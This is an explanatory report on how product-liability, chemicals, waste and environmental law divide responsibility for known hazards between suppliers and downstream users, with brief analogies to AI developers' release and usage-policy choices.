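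The standard itself treated information for safety as a way of controlling risk, so the manufacturer could count its effect and record a figure of one. The European edition of 2012 kept the same main text but added an annex comparing it with the EU's older directive on medical devices, which required manufacturers to inform users of residual risks. Under the annex's interpretation of the directive, this information came after risk reduction and couldn't add to it, so the manufacturer would have to record four.

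The strict reading stopped manufacturers from reaching an acceptable risk figure by adding instructions to a manual. The pump's instruction costs almost nothing to print, but it doesn't help a nurse on a night shift with no colleague nearby. The strict reading also led to an odd result in cases where information prevents harm that no practical design could. Many people with older pacemakers shouldn't enter an MRI scanner, and hospitals save lives by asking about pacemakers first. If information didn't count as reducing risk, a manufacturer would record the same risk for a scanner with a pacemaker warning as for one without it.

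The 2019 edition of ISO 14971 distinguishes more clearly between information for safety and disclosure of residual risk. Information for safety tells users what to do or avoid, and is the least preferred kind of control measure. Disclosure of residual risk tells them what danger remains so that they can decide whether to use the device, and it doesn't count as reducing risk. The Medical Device Regulation makes a similar distinction. The pump's manufacturer can now claim some benefit from its instruction, but it also has to verify that its control measures work. Watching nurses use the pump on a busy ward would be much better evidence of that than a copy of the manual.

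### How American courts compare a warning with a safer design

American product law is mostly state law, and no general rule requires a maker to go through the three steps before selling. Many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and academics. The Restatement has no legal force until a court adopts it.

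Under section 2 of the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and the product isn't reasonably safe without it. Under comment l to that section, if the maker can reasonably design a risk out, a warning that leaves much of the risk in place isn't an acceptable substitute. The warning may not reach the people who use the product, and those it reaches may be inattentive or have little reason to follow it. If no safer design is reasonable, an adequate warning will normally be enough.

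This is close to the European order, but the word "reasonable" allows for cost more explicitly. New York juries weigh a product's usefulness against its likelihood of causing injury. They also consider whether a safer version would still work at a reasonable price, whether the maker could spread the cost over its customers, and whether the injured person knew of the danger and could have avoided it. The injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, because the jury judges the product.

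### The press without a guard

The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Bexiga v. Havir Mfg. Corp.* (1972) concerned a machine much like the unguarded press in the earlier example. John Bexiga, an 18-year-old high-school student, worked nights in a factory. In June 1966 his foreman moved him to a ten-ton punch press he had never used. About once every ten seconds, he placed a small metal disc in it by hand and pressed a pedal to bring down the ram. After about 270 discs, he reached in to straighten one while his foot was on the pedal, and the ram crushed his hand.

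Havir had sold the press in 1961 with no safety device except a guard over the flywheel. Bexiga's expert, the mechanical engineer Andrew Gass, conceded that the custom of the trade was for buyers to fit any others, but testified that they "almost never" did. He proposed a pair of buttons, spaced so that the operator would need both hands to start the press. Manufacturers already fitted these to large presses, and Gass said they would suit any normal use of the small one.

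The lower courts dismissed the case. The appeal judges reasoned that Havir had expected the employer to add protection, and noted that state law required factory owners to guard their presses. The state's supreme court disagreed and reinstated the claim. Casebriefs' *Bexiga v. Havir Mfg. Corp*, a study guide, quotes the court's explanation that safety devices mattered too much to leave to "the haphazard conduct of the ultimate purchaser". The court reasoned that the only way to ensure every press had a safety device was to make the manufacturer responsible for installing one where feasible.

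A jury could therefore find the press defective unless a safety device would have made it unusable for its intended purposes. The employer's legal duty to fit a guard didn't cancel the manufacturer's duty to sell a reasonably safe press. The court seems to have given more weight to what buyers actually did than to what they were supposed to do under custom or statute.

### The bus without an alarm

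In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built* (1999), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, let a manufacturer leave the choice of a safety device to the buyer. A school bus had reversed into Concetta Scarangella, a driver for the Huntington Coach company, and severely injured her. Thomas Built Buses had offered Huntington an alarm that would sound whenever a driver put the bus into reverse, but Huntington had declined it. Scarangella argued that every school bus needs such an alarm because the driver always has a large blind spot behind the bus.

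The court ruled that her claim could not go to a jury. Pigott (2009), in *Passante v Agway Consumer Prods., Inc*, a later judgment of the same court, repeats the three conditions under which a product isn't defective for lack of an optional safety feature:

- The buyer is "thoroughly knowledgeable regarding the product and its use" and actually knows that the feature is available.
- There are normal circumstances of use in which the product isn't unreasonably dangerous without the feature.
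- The buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of doing without the feature in its own intended use.

Huntington clearly had the knowledge. The company ran 190 buses, and its president, Kevin Clifford, had worked there for more than 30 years and had led the state's association of school bus owners. Clifford knew about the alarm and deliberately declined it because, he said, "it screams".

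The court found that in normal use, Huntington's buses reversed only in the company's parking yard, away from schoolchildren and other members of the public. The people in the yard were mostly drivers, who could avoid a reversing bus by being careful. Clifford had also told drivers to sound their ordinary horns before backing up. The court concluded that the risk without an alarm wasn't substantial, even though Scarangella was hurt in that yard.

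Huntington could also weigh the alarm's benefits and risks better than Thomas could. It parked about 100 buses in a residential neighbourhood and knew that people there were already complaining about noise. Unlike Thomas, it could write rules for the yard and train the drivers.

The precaution Huntington chose may not have worked. In *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc.* (2019), Chief Judge DiFiore notes that there was no evidence the driver had sounded the horn, and that Scarangella hadn't heard one. Thomas was still excused because the test is who was in the better position to decide at the time of purchase. DiFiore also notes that workers' compensation law protected Huntington from direct liability for the injury. Scarangella therefore could hold neither company liable in court for the missing alarm. The rule depends on the buyer weighing the danger carefully, but an employer with this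 protection has less financial reason to do so.

### A buyer who doesn't know the hazard

Now suppose Clifford is new to the business. He sees the alarm on a list of options and declines it because of the noise, not knowing that drivers can't see much of what is behind the bus. The rest of the case stays the same.

The buyer knows that the alarm exists, but he is no longer "thoroughly knowledgeable" about the bus and its use. He also can't properly weigh the alarm's benefit against its noise, because he knows only about the noise. The yard is no more dangerous than before, so there are still normal circumstances in which the bus is reasonably safe without the alarm. But a manufacturer is protected only if all three conditions are met, so Thomas would lose its protection.

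Thomas could still win without the exception. The court would go back to the ordinary comparison of risks and benefits, and a jury might decide that a bus without the alarm was reasonably safe. But Scarangella would have a better chance of reaching a jury, provided she had enough evidence of a defect. Thomas could easily have avoided this by explaining the blind spot to Clifford before the sale.

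Before a manufacturer can leave a hazard for the buyer to control, the buyer has to know about both the hazard and the remedy. New York Appellate Digest's *The Defective-Design Cause of Action Against the Sellers of a Truck* (2021) reports that an appeal court reinstated a claim over a truck without a back-up alarm. The employer who had bought the truck may have understood that reversing trucks are dangerous, but he testified that he didn't know such an alarm was available.

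### When the buyer's choice isn't enough

A buyer's full knowledge of a hazard doesn't excuse the manufacturer for selling a product that is too dangerous in normal use. In *Passante*, warehouse worker Samuel Passante was lowering a dock leveler, a hinged ramp that bridges the gap between a loading dock and a truck. The operator pushes the ramp down by walking towards its edge, where a hinged lip collapses unless the truck supports it. The truck pulled away while Passante was standing on the lip, and he fell onto concrete and steel.

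Passante's employer had declined a device called Dok-Lok, which holds the truck in place. The cheapest version would have raised the leveler's price by more than half, and the automatic ones would have more than doubled it. Everyone agreed that the employer knew about levelers and about Dok-Lok. The court still reinstated the claim, because the companies hadn't shown that the leveler was reasonably safe in normal use without a restraint. The leveler was designed for a person of about 150 pounds. Passante weighed 140, and the evidence suggested that people of average weight or less had to step onto the lip to make the ramp work, so being careful wouldn't have protected them.

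Some of the best evidence against the manufacturer came from its own sales brochure, which warned that trucks creep forward "even with the brakes set and the wheels chocked". The manufacturer wrote this to sell Dok-Lok, but the warning also showed that the company knew how dangerous its leveler was without one.

Judge Smith dissented from Pigott's opinion because he read the condition on normal use differently. Pigott's majority asked whether the leveler would normally be safe without the restraint. Smith thought it was enough that some buyers can normally use the product without unreasonable danger, and each buyer can then decide whether it is one of them. Smith's reading fits the words "there exist normal circumstances of use" better, but it offers workers little protection, because almost any machine is fairly safe in some use.

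*Fasolas* raised the problem of a buyer that rents the product to someone else. A rental company had bought small loaders from Bobcat for about $22,000 each, without plastic cab doors, which cost $800 to $1,000 each. Elias Fasolas rented one of the loaders for two days to clear his family's land, and a small tree came through the open front and crushed him. The jury awarded $1 million and put half of the fault on the two Bobcat companies and half on the rental company.

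An intermediate court ruled that the Scarangella exception never applies to sales to rental companies, because they can't control what their customers do. DiFiore and the majority rejected that rule and ordered a new trial for Bobcat. A rental company can ask customers what they plan to do and refuse some of them, and employees of the rental company in this case testified that they did so. The loader took up to 150 attachments, and Bobcat recommended the door only for some of them. The majority feared that manufacturers would have to supply every rented loader with every safety device, which could make renting too expensive for occasional users.

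Judge Rivera answered in her dissent that the case was about only one device. She also thought the court should have looked at the renter's knowledge instead of the rental company's, because the renter decides how to use the loader, and a weekend gardener can't do an engineer's risk assessment after a five-minute explanation at the counter. The rental company's own employees had testified that they learned about the door only after the accident.

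Rivera's argument is persuasive for customers like Fasolas. The rental company could screen him, but it couldn't stop him from pushing at trees once he had driven the loader away. The majority's approach makes more sense for a fire department or a contractor with trained operators. The majority didn't decide that this rental company met the three conditions, and left open whether the jury at the new trial should consider them.

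### Why Bexiga and Scarangella can both stand

Bexiga and Scarangella were decided in different states, so neither binds the other state's courts. They are also easier to reconcile than they first seem, because the two courts relied on very different facts.

Bexiga had to put his hand under the ram every ten seconds, and a moment's inattention could maim him. The two-hand buttons would have suited every normal use of the press. Experience suggested that buyers wouldn't add protection themselves, and nothing suggested that his employer had deliberately chosen to do without it. Huntington, by contrast, was an experienced buyer that had thought about the alarm. Its buses reversed in one controlled place, where the alarm had a real drawback.

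If Huntington's drivers had regularly reversed into crowds of children outside schools, a court would have had good reason to treat the alarm as the Bexiga court treated the missing safety device. Gass admitted that an operator punching holes in a four-foot pipe would stand away from the press and wouldn't need a guardrail, which would get in the way. A manufacturer that sold presses only for that work would have a much better case for leaving a guardrail optional.

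The two decisions fit together less well on Smith's reading of the New York rule. An unguarded press may be safe enough for punching long pipes, which is a normal use. A manufacturer could cite that use and leave the choice to every buyer who knew about presses, including one who planned to have teenagers feed in small discs by hand. Pigott's reading avoids this result, which is a good reason to prefer it despite the wording.

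### Relying on a buyer to pass on a warning

Sometimes a supplier can't make its product any safer and can only warn people about the danger. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), the California Supreme Court considered when a supplier can leave the warning to its customer. Special Electric had supplied Johns-Manville with crocidolite, an especially dangerous type of asbestos. William Webb handled Johns-Manville pipes and later developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos.

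The court held that a supplier can meet its duty to warn the eventual users by adequately warning its immediate buyer, or by selling to a buyer that it knows is aware, or should be aware, of the specific danger. In both cases, the supplier must also actually and reasonably rely on the buyer to pass the warning on. Whether the reliance is reasonable depends on how serious the danger is, how likely the buyer is to warn the users, and how feasible it would be for the supplier to warn them directly.

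Special Electric failed this test. Johns-Manville knew a great deal about asbestos, but the evidence didn't establish that it knew about the particularly high risks of crocidolite. There was also no evidence that Special Electric had actually relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone. A supplier therefore can't decide after the injury that its customer was sophisticated enough to have handled the risk.

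### Suppliers of parts, and products that need them

A company that makes a component often can't know what products it will be used in. Under section 5 of the Restatement, the company is liable if the component itself is defective and the defect causes the harm. It is also liable if it takes a substantial part in integrating the component into the final product, the integration makes that product defective, and the defect causes the harm. A company that sells a sound electric motor isn't responsible when a customer puts it in a badly designed saw, but it may be if its engineers help design the saw.

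If motor manufacturers were responsible for the hazards of the machines their motors go into, they would have to study every machine that might contain one, even though the designer of a saw, for example, already knows where the blade will be. But section 5 doesn't protect a manufacturer whose component is unsafe in itself, even if the customer is an expert.

The US Supreme Court dealt with the opposite situation in *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), a maritime case. Several companies had sold the Navy pumps, blowers and turbines without the asbestos insulation the equipment needed to run properly, and the Navy added it later. Two sailors exposed to asbestos developed cancer, and their families sued. The companies argued that they should be liable only for what they had sold. The families argued that manufacturers should be liable whenever they could foresee that someone might add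 a dangerous part.

The Court chose a rule between these positions. A manufacturer has a duty to warn if its product requires the added part, it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and it has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger. The first condition matters because someone could foreseeably combine almost any product with something harmful. The rule doesn't oblige the manufacturer to redesign its pump, and courts outside maritime law don't have to follow it.

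European machinery law divides the work between component makers and integrators in a similar way. A company that sells partly completed machinery doesn't have to meet requirements that only the final assembler can meet, but it must still follow the order of precedence for its own part. If a buyer later makes a substantial modification that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan, the buyer takes on a manufacturer's duties for the modified machine.

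### What the buyer knows, what the buyer can do, and what a safer design costs

Each of these rules depends on at least one of three things: what the buyer knows, what the buyer can do about the hazard, and what a safer design would cost the manufacturer. The buyer's knowledge helps the manufacturer only if it is specific enough. Johns-Manville knew about asbestos in general, and the employer in the truck case may have known that reversing is dangerous, but that knowledge did not decide either case.

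Knowing about a hazard also does little for a buyer who can't act on it. Huntington could set rules for its yard because it owned the yard and employed the drivers. Passante would still have been too light to lower the ramp without standing on it, even if he had read every warning about the lip. The person who knows about the hazard may also not be the person in danger. The courts accept this more readily when an employer knows and its staff are at risk than Rivera would when a rental company knows and its customers are at risk.

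Any usefulness that a safer design takes away, such as quiet nights for Huntington's neighbours, counts against it. The design's cost also depends on who installs it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manufacturer can fit two-hand buttons to a press for $200, while a factory owner would pay $500 to add them later. Fitting them to 1,000 presses costs the manufacturer $200,000 and protects every operator. If the manufacturer leaves the job to buyers and 40% of them do it, they spend the same $200,000 in total, and 600 presses stay unprotected.

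The comparison changes if 900 of the 1,000 buyers punch only long pipes and don't need the buttons. The manufacturer would then spend $180,000 on devices that protect nobody. It would have a good argument for selling them as an option, as long as it made sure the other 100 buyers knew what they were turning down.

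## How does environmental law divide the duty to control a known hazard?

The machines in the product-safety cases mostly went from one maker to one buyer, but a chemical can pass through several companies, change form and end up in a river. Environmental law therefore has to divide the work of controlling it among people who may never deal with each other. The EU's chemicals law gives each company in the supply chain a share of that work. Waste laws instead keep some duties with the company that produced the waste, even after a contractor has taken it away. The US Supreme Court has also ruled on whether a company that sells a useful chemical, knowing some will leak, must pay for the clean-up.

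### A solvent on its way to a workshop

The EU's main chemicals law is REACH (registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals), formally *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006). The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) runs the registration system. Its *Guidance for downstream users* (2014) explains that REACH reversed the burden of proof, so manufacturers, importers and users now have to ensure that their chemicals don't harm people or the environment.

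A company that makes 200 tonnes of a hazardous solvent a year might sell it to a paint maker, which sells paint to a workshop that sprays furniture. The solvent company must register any chemical it makes in quantities of one tonne or more a year, and at ten tonnes or more it must also assess the chemical's safety. For each use it expects, it estimates how much of the solvent people and the environment would be exposed to. It then writes an exposure scenario, which sets out the conditions that control the risk, such as the hours of work, the ventilation and the type of gloves. It sends these scenarios to the paint maker with the safety data sheet, the standard document on a chemical's hazards.

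The solvent company may know little about spraying furniture, so ECHA encourages trade associations to collect typical uses from their members and give manufacturers this information before the assessment.

The paint maker applies the controls for its own mixing. It also has to work out what the workshop needs to know, since the scenarios cover only the solvent and the workshop is buying a mixture. The workshop has 12 months from receiving the data sheet to put its controls in place.

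Say the scenario for spraying requires an extractor, and the workshop has one. But the workshop also sprays built-in wardrobes in customers' homes, without an extractor, and no scenario covers that. It has several options:

- It can stop spraying in homes, or buy a portable extractor that meets the conditions.
- It can describe the use to the paint maker in writing and ask for a scenario that covers it. The paint maker can write one or pass the request up to the solvent company. For a registered chemical, the supplier has to respond within a month or before the next delivery, whichever is later.
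- It can assess the use itself and write its own safety report. In that case it also has to tell ECHA about the use.

A small workshop probably uses less than a tonne of the paint a year, so Article 37 of REACH exempts it from writing the report. It must still consider how it uses the paint and apply measures that adequately control the risk. The exemption saves some paperwork, but the workshop may need expert help to identify those measures.

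If the solvent company assesses spraying in homes and decides that it can't support the use because of the danger to health, it has to give its reasons in writing to ECHA and the workshop. It may still supply the solvent as long as it includes those reasons. A supplier therefore doesn't breach this rule by selling to a customer that it knows intends to ignore its advice. Public authorities can restrict or ban a use that they find too dangerous, but that process is separate and slower.

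Companies that use a chemical must also report information back to their suppliers. If the workshop's painters find that the solvent eats through the recommended gloves, the workshop must tell its supplier without delay. AI companies' usage policies don't put a comparable duty on integrators.

The basic division of duties seems likely to last. The European Commission announced in April 2026 that it wouldn't propose the full revision of REACH it had been planning since 2020, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). C&I's *EU REACH regulation* quotes the Commission as saying it still wants to simplify the law by other means and improve enforcement.

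### Matching the controls to the user

ECHA's *An illustrative example of the exposure scenarios* (2017) illustrates such scenarios with an imaginary paint ingredient. The ingredient is only mildly toxic and hardly evaporates, so a real solvent would need stricter controls on vapour. The last column of the table gives each worker's estimated exposure divided by the level that counts as safe, so a figure below 1 means the controls are sufficient.

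| User | Highest concentration | Main controls | Exposure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint maker's staff, mixing in open vessels | 100% | Extraction that removes at least 90%, gloves, eye protection, supervision | 0.645 |
| Factory staff, spraying | 2% | Extraction that removes at least 95%, gloves and sleeves, supervision | 0.751 |
| Professional painter, spraying indoors | 2% | Respirator that removes at least 90%, gloves and sleeves | 0.995 |

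The professional painter has almost no margin. If the respirator removes exactly 90% of what the painter would otherwise inhale, working without it increases the amount inhaled tenfold and raises the ratio to about 4.4. In the factory, one extractor protects everyone nearby without relying on each worker to remember a respirator.

ECHA also recommends respirators for the factory staff, but only as good practice, because under the assessment, extraction alone already makes the risk acceptable. ECHA tells suppliers to separate such advice clearly from the conditions the assessment depends on. OpenAI doesn't make this distinction for its API customers.

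The same introduction says suppliers should generally leave out conditions that the recipient can't control. The flow rate at the local sewage works affects how much of the chemical reaches the river, but a house painter can't change it, so the painter's scenario omits it. The assessment still depends on the flow rate, so the supplier is relying on the sewage works too.

People who paint their own living rooms don't receive a data sheet. ECHA addresses the consumer scenario to the paint maker instead. For solvent-rich paint, the scenario assumes a concentration of no more than 1%, at most a kilogram of paint at a time, and two hours' work in a small room. The paint maker has to compare its product and instructions with those assumptions, so control of the hazard stays with the last company that can change the paint.

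### Waste that remains the producer's problem

Waste law addresses a different problem because a contractor who has already been paid to take waste away can make more money by dumping it. A buyer of solvent, by contrast, wants the solvent and so has some reason to store it carefully.

Section 34 of the UK's Environmental Protection Act 1990 imposes a duty of care on everyone who produces, carries, keeps, treats or disposes of commercial or industrial waste. They must take all reasonable measures to stop others from dealing with the waste illegally and to prevent it from escaping their own control or anyone else's. They may hand it only to an authorised person, and must supply a written description that lets the next holder deal with it properly.

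A business that hands over waste must take reasonable care over what happens to it next. If a garage gives its used oil to a carrier who charges half the normal price and offers no paperwork, it has probably committed an offence, even if it never learns where the oil went. If it checks the carrier's registration, describes the oil accurately and has no reason for suspicion, it has probably done enough, even if the carrier later dumps the load. Householders need only take reasonable steps to give their rubbish to someone authorised.

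The American rules for hazardous waste add a check that the waste reaches its destination. Under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976, regulators track this waste from "cradle to grave". The business that generates the waste must determine whether it is hazardous and name the receiving site on a manifest, a form that travels with the load. The receiving site then confirms delivery. If the confirmation doesn't arrive in time, a large generator must find out why and, if the load remains unaccounted for, report this to the authorities.

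A second American statute, the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980 (CERCLA, or Superfund), determines who pays to clean up contaminated land. The government can recover clean-up costs from a site's owners and operators, from some transporters, and from anyone who "arranged for disposal" of a hazardous substance there. Liability is strict, so even a factory that paid a licensed contractor to bury its waste can owe money. The contractor can agree to reimburse the factory, but the government can still collect from the factory. If the contractor goes bankrupt, the factory still has to pay and can recover little from the contractor.

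Extended producer responsibility applies a similar idea to consumer goods. Governments make the producer responsible, financially or practically, for its product once the owner has finished with it. Under the EU's 2012 directive on electrical waste, a company that sells household fridges must guarantee at the time of sale that money will be available to treat them as waste, even if the company has closed by then. It can do this by joining an industry scheme, buying recycling insurance or putting money in a blocked bank account. The owner still has to take the fridge to a collection point, and the guarantee does not prevent owners from dumping fridges elsewhere.

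This works because fridges wear out predictably. A producer can estimate how many will come back and what each will cost, and include the amount in the price.

### Shell and the leaking pesticide

In *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), the US Supreme Court considered whether a company that sells an unused chemical, and so isn't getting rid of waste, has still "arranged for disposal" if some of the chemical ends up on the ground.

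Brown & Bryant distributed farm chemicals in Arvin, California, from 1960. It bought a pesticide called D-D from Shell, at first in 55-gallon drums. From the mid-1960s Shell required its distributors to keep bulk tanks, and delivered the pesticide by tanker. Workers put buckets under the hoses to catch drips, but the buckets overflowed or fell over. D-D also corroded tanks and valves. D-D and other chemicals seeped into the soil and groundwater and threatened a possible source of drinking water.

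Shell knew that its distributors often spilled D-D. In the late 1970s it gave them detailed safety manuals and offered discounts to those that improved their equipment. Later it required an inspection by a qualified engineer and a signed statement that the distributor was complying with the law. Brown & Bryant went through this process and reported improvements in 1981, but the trial court still found it a "sloppy" operator. The company was insolvent when it stopped trading in 1989.

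The federal and California governments cleaned up the site and sued Shell, along with two railway companies that owned part of the land. They argued that CERCLA defines disposal to include "spilling" and "leaking", which are usually accidental, so a company that arranges deliveries knowing that they will cause spills has arranged for disposal. The appeals court agreed, reasoning that disposal could be a foreseeable by-product of a sale without being its purpose.

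The Supreme Court ruled for Shell by eight votes to one, reasoning that "arrange" ordinarily means acting for a particular purpose. A company that pays someone to take away useless chemicals is clearly liable, while one that sells a useful product is clearly not liable if the buyer later dumps it without the seller's knowledge. In cases between these two, courts must look at the seller's actual purpose. Shell would have been liable if it had intended some of the D-D to spill during delivery. Its knowledge that spills happened could be evidence of this intention, but "knowledge alone is insufficient" to prove it.

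The governments make a good point about the definition, but it doesn't settle the case. The words "spilling" and "leaking" still matter for a site's owner or operator, who can be liable for an accident without having arranged anything.

Ginsburg (2009) dissented in *Burlington N. & S. F. R. Co. v. United States*, although she called the question close. She thought Shell had done more than know about the spills, which had routinely occurred during deliveries for more than 20 years. Shell had switched from drums, which prevented such spills, to bulk shipments because they were cheaper, and it had specified the equipment for unloading the tankers.

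Ginsburg also objected to the weight the majority gave the delivery terms, under which Brown & Bryant took charge of the D-D on arrival. Shell's lawyer accepted that if ownership had passed only when unloading was complete, Shell would have owned the spilled chemical. Ginsburg thought liability shouldn't depend on a detail the shipper can change in its standard contract.

### How much did Shell's precautions matter?

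The Court treated the manuals, discounts and inspections as evidence that Shell didn't want the spills, but did not make them a condition of avoiding liability. On a strict reading of the test, a seller that had done nothing to prevent spills might still avoid liability by arguing that it didn't want them.

The ruling may not protect an indifferent seller, though. The Court said that knowledge was insufficient "given these facts", and the facts included Shell's efforts to reduce spills. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Case Summary* describes the ruling as covering a party that "took numerous steps to reduce the likelihood of those spills".

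The Supreme Court's ruling has a clear advantage over the appeal court's approach because a safety programme now helps the supplier's case. The appeal judges had counted Shell's advice and supervision on safe handling as a reason to hold it liable, so a cautious lawyer might have told other suppliers to stop giving advice.

But the Court didn't assess how good the programme was or compare it with a safer design, because the majority's question was what Shell intended. Shell began the programme more than ten years after introducing bulk delivery, and the spills continued. Under product-safety law, manuals and discounts are also weaker measures than a safer design, which Shell had already used when it sold D-D in drums.

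### When the downstream party can't pay

By 1998 the two governments had spent more than $8 million at Arvin, and Brown & Bryant had no money to repay them. The trial court held the railways liable for 9% of the cost and Shell for 6%. The railways owned 19% of the site and had leased that part to Brown & Bryant for 45% of the time the company operated. Two chemicals that accounted for about two-thirds of the contamination had spilled on the railways' land. Multiplying the three figures gives about 6%, which the judge raised to 9% to allow for errors.

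The appeal court thought there was too little evidence for such a calculation and held Shell and the railways each liable for the whole bill. The Supreme Court restored the railways' 9% share. The railways therefore owed $720,000 of the first $8 million, which left the public to pay about $7.3 million.

Shell's victory accounts for only a small part of what the public paid. If the Court had found Shell liable for its 6%, Shell would have owed $480,000, and the public would still have paid $6.8 million. The decision to divide the bill cost taxpayers far more, because the company responsible for the largest share was bankrupt. If the Court had cleared Shell but refused to divide the bill, the railways would have owed all of it, although most of the spills happened on someone else's land.

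The rules differ most in what they do about such a shortfall.

| Rule | Who must know about the hazard | Who must act | Who pays if the downstream party is insolvent |
|---|---|---|---|
| REACH | The supplier assesses it; users report problems | Each company, for its own use | REACH leaves this to insurance and national liability law |
| UK duty of care for waste | Each holder, who describes the waste to the next | Each holder, as far as is reasonable | Often a landowner or public authority |
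| US hazardous-waste rules and CERCLA | The business that generates the waste | The generator, the carrier and the disposal site | The generator and other liable companies, if they have money |
| EU rules on electrical waste | The producer, who must plan for the product's disposal | Producers fund treatment; recyclers carry it out | Producers, through the guarantee or scheme |
| CERCLA, for a useful product sold without intent to dispose | The arranger rule gives the seller no duty to find out | The buyer, once it has the product | Other liable companies, then the public |

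Of these laws, REACH sets out in the most detail who has to know about a hazard and act on it, but it doesn't provide money if the workshop closes and its painters fall ill. The guarantee for electrical waste provides money but doesn't give the producer any control over how people throw fridges away. Congress has also spread some of the cost of abandoned sites across industry by again taxing certain chemicals, since 2022, to support the Superfund programme, so careful manufacturers help pay to clean up contamination that careless ones caused.

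### Is the seller a polluter?

Under the polluter-pays principle, whoever causes pollution should pay to prevent and control it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development adopted the principle in 1972, and it is now in Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The principle doesn't identify the polluter, however. At Arvin, for example, Brown & Bryant spilled the D-D, Shell chose how it was delivered, and both made money from the chemical.

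If Shell and its distributor can both pay for contamination, it may not matter much which one is liable. In a made-up example, bulk delivery is $300 cheaper than drums but causes $500 of contamination. If either company has to pay the $500, they will use drums and the distributor will pay a higher price. But if the distributor will be bankrupt before payment is due and nobody can charge Shell, the two companies will use bulk delivery, save $300, and leave the public with a $500 cost. The case for making the seller pay is therefore strongest when its customers are poor.

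Ginsburg took CERCLA's purpose to be making those who contribute to contamination pay for cleanup instead of taxpayers. Spills happened at every delivery and were almost as predictable as the eventual disposal of a fridge, so Shell could have included their cost in its price.

The main objection to making Shell pay is that it didn't run the site. If Shell had been liable for every spill, Brown & Bryant would have had less reason to replace a worn hose, and Shell might have stopped selling to small distributors. Careful distributors would also have paid higher prices to cover other distributors' spills.

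The European Court of Justice took a middle position in *Commune de Mesquer* (2008). The tanker *Erika* had sunk off Brittany in 1999 while carrying heavy fuel oil, and a French municipality sought its clean-up costs from two companies in the Total group. The court accepted that the oil was a product when loaded, but held that it became waste once it had spilled and mixed with water and sediment. National law had to make the oil's producer pay any costs that the shipowner, the charterer and the international compensation fund didn't cover, but only if the producer's conduct had contributed to the risk of the spill. The court gave the choice of ship as an example of such conduct by a company that both sold the oil and chartered the tanker.

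Shell might well have lost under that test because it insisted on bulk tanks and specified the unloading equipment, although its safety programme would have counted in its favour. An AI developer also supplies a useful product, so it is more like Shell than like a factory with waste to bury. Its choice between an API and an open-weight release affects what can go wrong afterwards, much as the choice between drums and tankers did at Arvin.

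## May an approval rely on precautions that others must take?

The courts judged Shell and Total after the spills, but a public agency that licenses a ski resort or a weedkiller has to decide before any harm occurs. Safety often depends on precautions that others must take. A county may have to restrict wood stoves, or a farmer may have to wait for the wind to drop before spraying. Courts have differed on how far an agency can rely on others to take these precautions, partly because some statutes limit the harm an agency may approve and others only require it to study the harm.

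### A ski resort and a county's wood stoves

In 1978 Methow Recreation applied for a permit to run a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest in Washington State. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the US Forest Service had to study the environmental effects before it decided. It found that the lifts and runs would do little harm by themselves, and that most of the damage would come from private owners building for visitors in the valley below. Even without the resort, smoke from fireplaces, wood stoves and cars was likely to push air quality below state standards, and the resort would make this worse. The new buildings would also take winter range from a herd of more than 30,000 mule deer. The Forest Service thought the herd might shrink by 15%, while the state's game department feared a loss of more than 50%.

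The Forest Service had no power over the valley. Its study listed steps that the county and state could take, such as limiting the number of stoves and rezoning the deer's winter range. The Service then approved a resort with 16 lifts and room for 8,200 skiers. Objectors sued, and an appeal court ruled that the Service had to develop the necessary measures before granting a permit. The judges thought the Service's agreement with the county and state gave "no assurance whatsoever" that anyone would achieve its aims.

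The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). In the opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, Justice Stevens reasoned that NEPA prescribes a procedure but no particular result. Because the county and state had authority over the valley, he thought it would be "incongruous" to make the Forest Service wait for them to decide what to do. He added in a footnote that an agency doesn't need an assurance that third parties will carry out particular measures. Stevens accepted that the Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the entire herd.

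The Service still had to discuss the possible measures in reasonable detail. Stevens explained that a harm that can be fully cured at small public expense is less serious than one that vast spending would only reduce. The study also gave the county notice of what was coming and time to prepare.

NEPA sets no limit on harm, so the Court didn't have to decide whether the remaining damage was acceptable. An approval body whose own rules set a limit, as OpenAI's do for severe harm, can't rely on the same reasoning. If it finds the risk low only because it expects the county to restrict stoves, the risk includes the chance that the county won't. Stevens noted that other statutes are stricter. Under the Endangered Species Act, a federal agency must ensure that what it authorises isn't likely to jeopardise an endangered species. If the deer had been endangered, a list of things the county might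 do would have been much weaker support for the permit.

### Effects that an agency may leave out

The Forest Service did study what would happen in the valley. In 2025 the Supreme Court considered whether an agency must study such effects at all.

Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* describes how the Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, approved an 88-mile line in 2021 to carry waxy crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The Board's environmental study had 637 pages, plus 3,000 pages of appendices. Opponents argued that the Board should also have considered the extra drilling in the basin and the extra refining on the Gulf Coast. An appeal court agreed, because the Board could prevent both by refusing the railway.

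The Supreme Court reversed this in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, by eight votes to none according to SCOTUSblog's page on the case. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, told courts to defer to an agency's decision about where its study should stop. The Board could leave out the drilling and refining, even if they were foreseeable, because they were separate projects that it didn't regulate and that third parties would start, if anyone did. The other three justices agreed for a narrower reason. The Board's statute barred it from rejecting a railway over what its trains would carry, so a study of the oil could not have changed its decision.

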